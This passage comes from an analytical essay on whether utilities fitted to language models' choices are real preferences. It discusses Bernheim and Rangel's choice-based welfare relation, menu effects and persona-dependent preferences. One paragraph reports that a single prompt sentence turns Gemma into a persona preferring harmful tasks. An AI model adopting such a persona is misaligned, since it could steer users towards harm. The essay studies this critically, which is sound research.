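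Successful predictions could still support the fixed-utility account. Suppose the wording that gives a 40-dollar threshold makes the assistant more reluctant to say Yes, by an amount worth 20 dollars. A researcher who estimated this reluctance from other offers should be able to subtract it and recover a value of 20 dollars. If the same correction worked for waits, walks and delayed meals, it would be reasonable to speak of a value and a bias. But if each question needed its own correction, the supposed true value would not help predict the assistant's answers.

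### Keeping only what survives

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of a true preference. They describe each choice situation as a set of options plus an ancillary condition, which is a feature such as the labelling of the options that may affect the choice but shouldn't count in judging the outcome. Option x then ranks above option y, written

x P* y

if the chooser never picks y when x is available, in any of the situations that the analyst has decided to count. If the choices conflict, the options stay unranked.

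Suppose for simplicity that the three wordings are the ancillary conditions, and that the assistant always advises waiting above the threshold for each wording and never below it. For a payment above 40 dollars, it recommends waiting under every wording, so waiting ranks above going straight in. Below 15 dollars, going straight in ranks above waiting. Between 15 and 40 dollars, the recommendation depends on the wording, so P* ranks neither option above the other. The hour's value is therefore a range from 15 to 40 dollars. The threshold of 20 dollars doesn't affect this range, which depends only on the lowest and highest thresholds.

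An unranked pair differs from a tie. If waiting for 25 dollars were exactly as good as going straight in, an extra dollar should make waiting better, but at 26 dollars the assistant's preference still depends on the wording. But P* can rank a 26-dollar wait above a 25-dollar one if the assistant prefers the larger payment under every wording.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. Suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. From a menu of all three, the chooser can't pick b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But it has to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. The proof requires a choice from all three options at once. Most experiments on language models offer only two at a time, and Bernheim and Rangel show that P* can then contain a cycle.

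If the assistant picks an option from a menu under at least one wording that counts, P* also does not rank any other option on that menu above it. The drawback is that each new wording can widen the range but never narrow it. A fourth wording with a threshold of 200 dollars would stretch the range to between 15 and 200 dollars, even if the assistant had misread it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, and want them to state their reasons. Excluding the 40-dollar wording would reduce the range to between 15 and 20 dollars. Infante and colleagues regard such exclusions as another form of purification, though here the analyst only has to justify discarding some answers, not claim to know the true one.

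Applying P* to a language model also requires deciding how to handle noise, because sampled answers can vary near the threshold. If log odds change by 0.5 per dollar and the researcher requires 95% agreement under every wording, the range grows from $15–40 to about $9–46.

Bernheim and Rangel developed the criterion to guide policies that affect people's welfare, and they argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices. That reason doesn't apply to an assistant deciding how someone else should spend an hour. For a model, P* is useful because it describes which recommendations don't depend on the wording. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, a criterion of this kind would probably keep much of the broad order between categories of outcome and leave many closer comparisons unranked.

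### Choices that depend on the menu

P* requires the analyst to decide what belongs to an option and what is ancillary, and a defender of the context account can reject that decision. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

One of his examples is a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When someone adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Adding the large slice has reversed her choice between the other two, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. But her behaviour makes sense once we know that she doesn't want to seem greedy.

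A menu can also provide information. In an example that goes back to Luce and Raiffa (1957), a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The customer may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak well.

These examples give reason not to treat every violation of an axiom as an error, but they don't excuse every violation. When Buchanan and Foster added a worse portfolio to a choice between two others, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other often changed. The prompt already gave the expected return and risk of every portfolio, so the extra one provided no information about the others. A rule like the cake eater's could still explain some of the changes. If a model avoids the riskiest portfolio on the menu, adding an even riskier one makes the previous riskiest acceptable.

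Such a rule is testable because it applies to new menus. If someone adds a slice larger than all the others, the cake eater should take the slice that used to be the largest. Likewise, if an assistant demands 40 dollars because the prompt mentions "sitting around", other prompts with that phrase should also raise its threshold, and prompts without it shouldn't.

The context account loses this advantage if every prompt counts as a new context. Suppose ten prompts offer ten different payments for the same wait. If one utility governs all the answers and more money is better, the assistant must say No up to some payment and Yes above it. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible answer patterns satisfy this. But if we describe each option as "waiting for this payment, as worded in this prompt" or "going straight in, as worded in this prompt", each option appears in only one question. We can then give the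 higher utility to whichever option the assistant chose, so all 1,024 patterns fit. No result could show that the utility is unstable, and the utility can't predict the answer to an eleventh prompt.

Bernheim and Rangel object to unlimited redescription for the same reason. They suggest counting a feature as part of the option only if it would stay the same when somebody else made the decision, and treating other features as ancillary. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it for you, but it is no longer "chosen by you on Monday". By this test, the chairs in the waiting room are part of the option, since they are there whoever decides, and the order in which a prompt lists the answers is ancillary.

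### Whether the character has the preference

Under the delegation test, the model's role would also count as ancillary, because the role belongs to the chooser. That seems wrong if the role determines whose preferences we are measuring. A doctor and a salesman may give different advice about the same pill, and we wouldn't average their answers to learn what one person values.

On the character account, we should look for stability within a role. Abels and colleagues found some, since utilities fitted to a persona in one game predicted its choices in another. But Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk changed greatly between wordings even without an assigned persona. Saying that each wording called up a slightly different character would make the account as untestable as one that treats every prompt as a new context, unless we had an independent way to identify the character.

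It is also possible that one agent with its own preferences plays all the characters, as an actor does. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looked for signs of this. A probe trained on Gemma 3's default assistant predicted the utilities of other personas better than the assistant's own utilities did. For example, the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.24, while the assistant's utilities correlated with them at −0.15. This fits the steering evidence that the personas share part of a mechanism. However, probes trained on different personas showed no clear pull towards a common set of preferences that might belong to an underlying agent. This is only weak evidence against such an agent, since the probes could detect only simple patterns in choices between tasks.

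### People are inconsistent too

A common defence of ascribing preferences to models despite their inconsistency is that people are inconsistent too, and we still ascribe preferences to them.

The mug experiment and fifty years of research on preference reversals show that people are inconsistent. We still ascribe preferences to them, but more selectively than the argument implies. We say that Joe likes cake, but we don't usually say that he values it at exactly $3.12 more than fruit, and we would stop giving a figure if it doubled with the wording of the question. Thoma (2023) argues in *Reply to Hausman* that the mental states behind choices are, much of the time, partial evaluations of particular aspects of the options instead of complete rankings. The human case therefore supports ascribing rough preferences despite some inconsistency, but gives little support for ascribing a precise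 exchange rate.

The argument also holds only if models are inconsistent in roughly the way people are. Some patterns are similar, including the effects of describing outcomes as gains or losses. But a single sentence in the prompt can turn Gemma into a character that prefers harmful tasks, and few people's preferences reverse so easily. An actor who plays a villain also returns to the same life and tastes after the performance.

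Even if models and people were inconsistent in identical ways, this would show only that such inconsistencies don't rule out preferences in models. We ascribe preferences to people because of other evidence. People feel hunger and boredom, remember what they wanted yesterday, and work and pay to get it. When one way of reaching a goal is blocked, they try another. We also know from our own experience what it is like to want something, and other people are built much as we are.

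People may also treat a contradiction in their preferences as a problem to solve. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between gambles violated the axioms he had proposed for rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, decided that one of his choices was an error, and reversed it, although he still felt drawn to the original. He was prepared to stand by the view he reached, though Infante and colleagues note that it need not have been the uniquely correct answer.

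Models have counterparts to some of this evidence. Gemma has an internal direction that controls its choices between tasks, and models make fewer contradictory choices as they become more capable. The evidence that they work harder for outcomes they prefer is mixed. A model can revise an answer when a user points out a contradiction, but unless the software stores the revision, the next conversation starts without it. Hunger and boredom have no established counterparts in models. A model could have preferences without any of these things, but we would need a reason other than the comparison with people to think so.

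### Utility as a summary

One can treat a utility as just a summary of a model's choices and leave open what the model really prefers. On this as-if view, "the assistant values an hour at 20 dollars" means that it chooses as if it did, within a stated range of payments, waits and prompts. Bernheim and Rangel regard utilities this way, as tools for organising knowledge of behaviour and predicting unobserved choices. Infante and colleagues similarly say that expected utility theory approximates people's choices, but not the reasoning behind them.

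In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) rejects the tradition behind this view. He holds that a preference is a person's overall judgement of how options compare, and that the theory of rational choice restates the everyday practice of explaining actions by what people believe and want. A summary of choices can't explain those choices in this way. Saying that the assistant advised refusing 15 dollars because it chooses as if an hour were worth 20 only repeats that it advises refusing such offers.

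For someone deploying an assistant, the more serious objection is that a summary of past answers gives no reason to predict answers outside the range it covers. Suppose a researcher has fitted a utility to payments of 5 to 30 dollars for an hour's wait, all under one wording. To apply it to a two-hour wait or a new wording, the researcher has to assume that the mechanism that produced the old answers will work the same way on the new question, and the as-if view leaves out the mechanism.

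A defender can fairly reply that a good record justifies some extrapolation even if the mechanism is unknown. If a utility fitted to ten wordings has correctly predicted the next twenty, it will probably predict another wording of the same kind, though this is weaker evidence about other kinds of prompt. Trhlik and colleagues note that the preferences in *Utility Engineering* stayed coherent when the researchers translated the prompts into seven languages, changed the capitalisation and phrasing, or added unrelated text. But in their own five models, exchange rates typically changed by more than a factor of two when the writing task changed, for example to a school essay or a news article.
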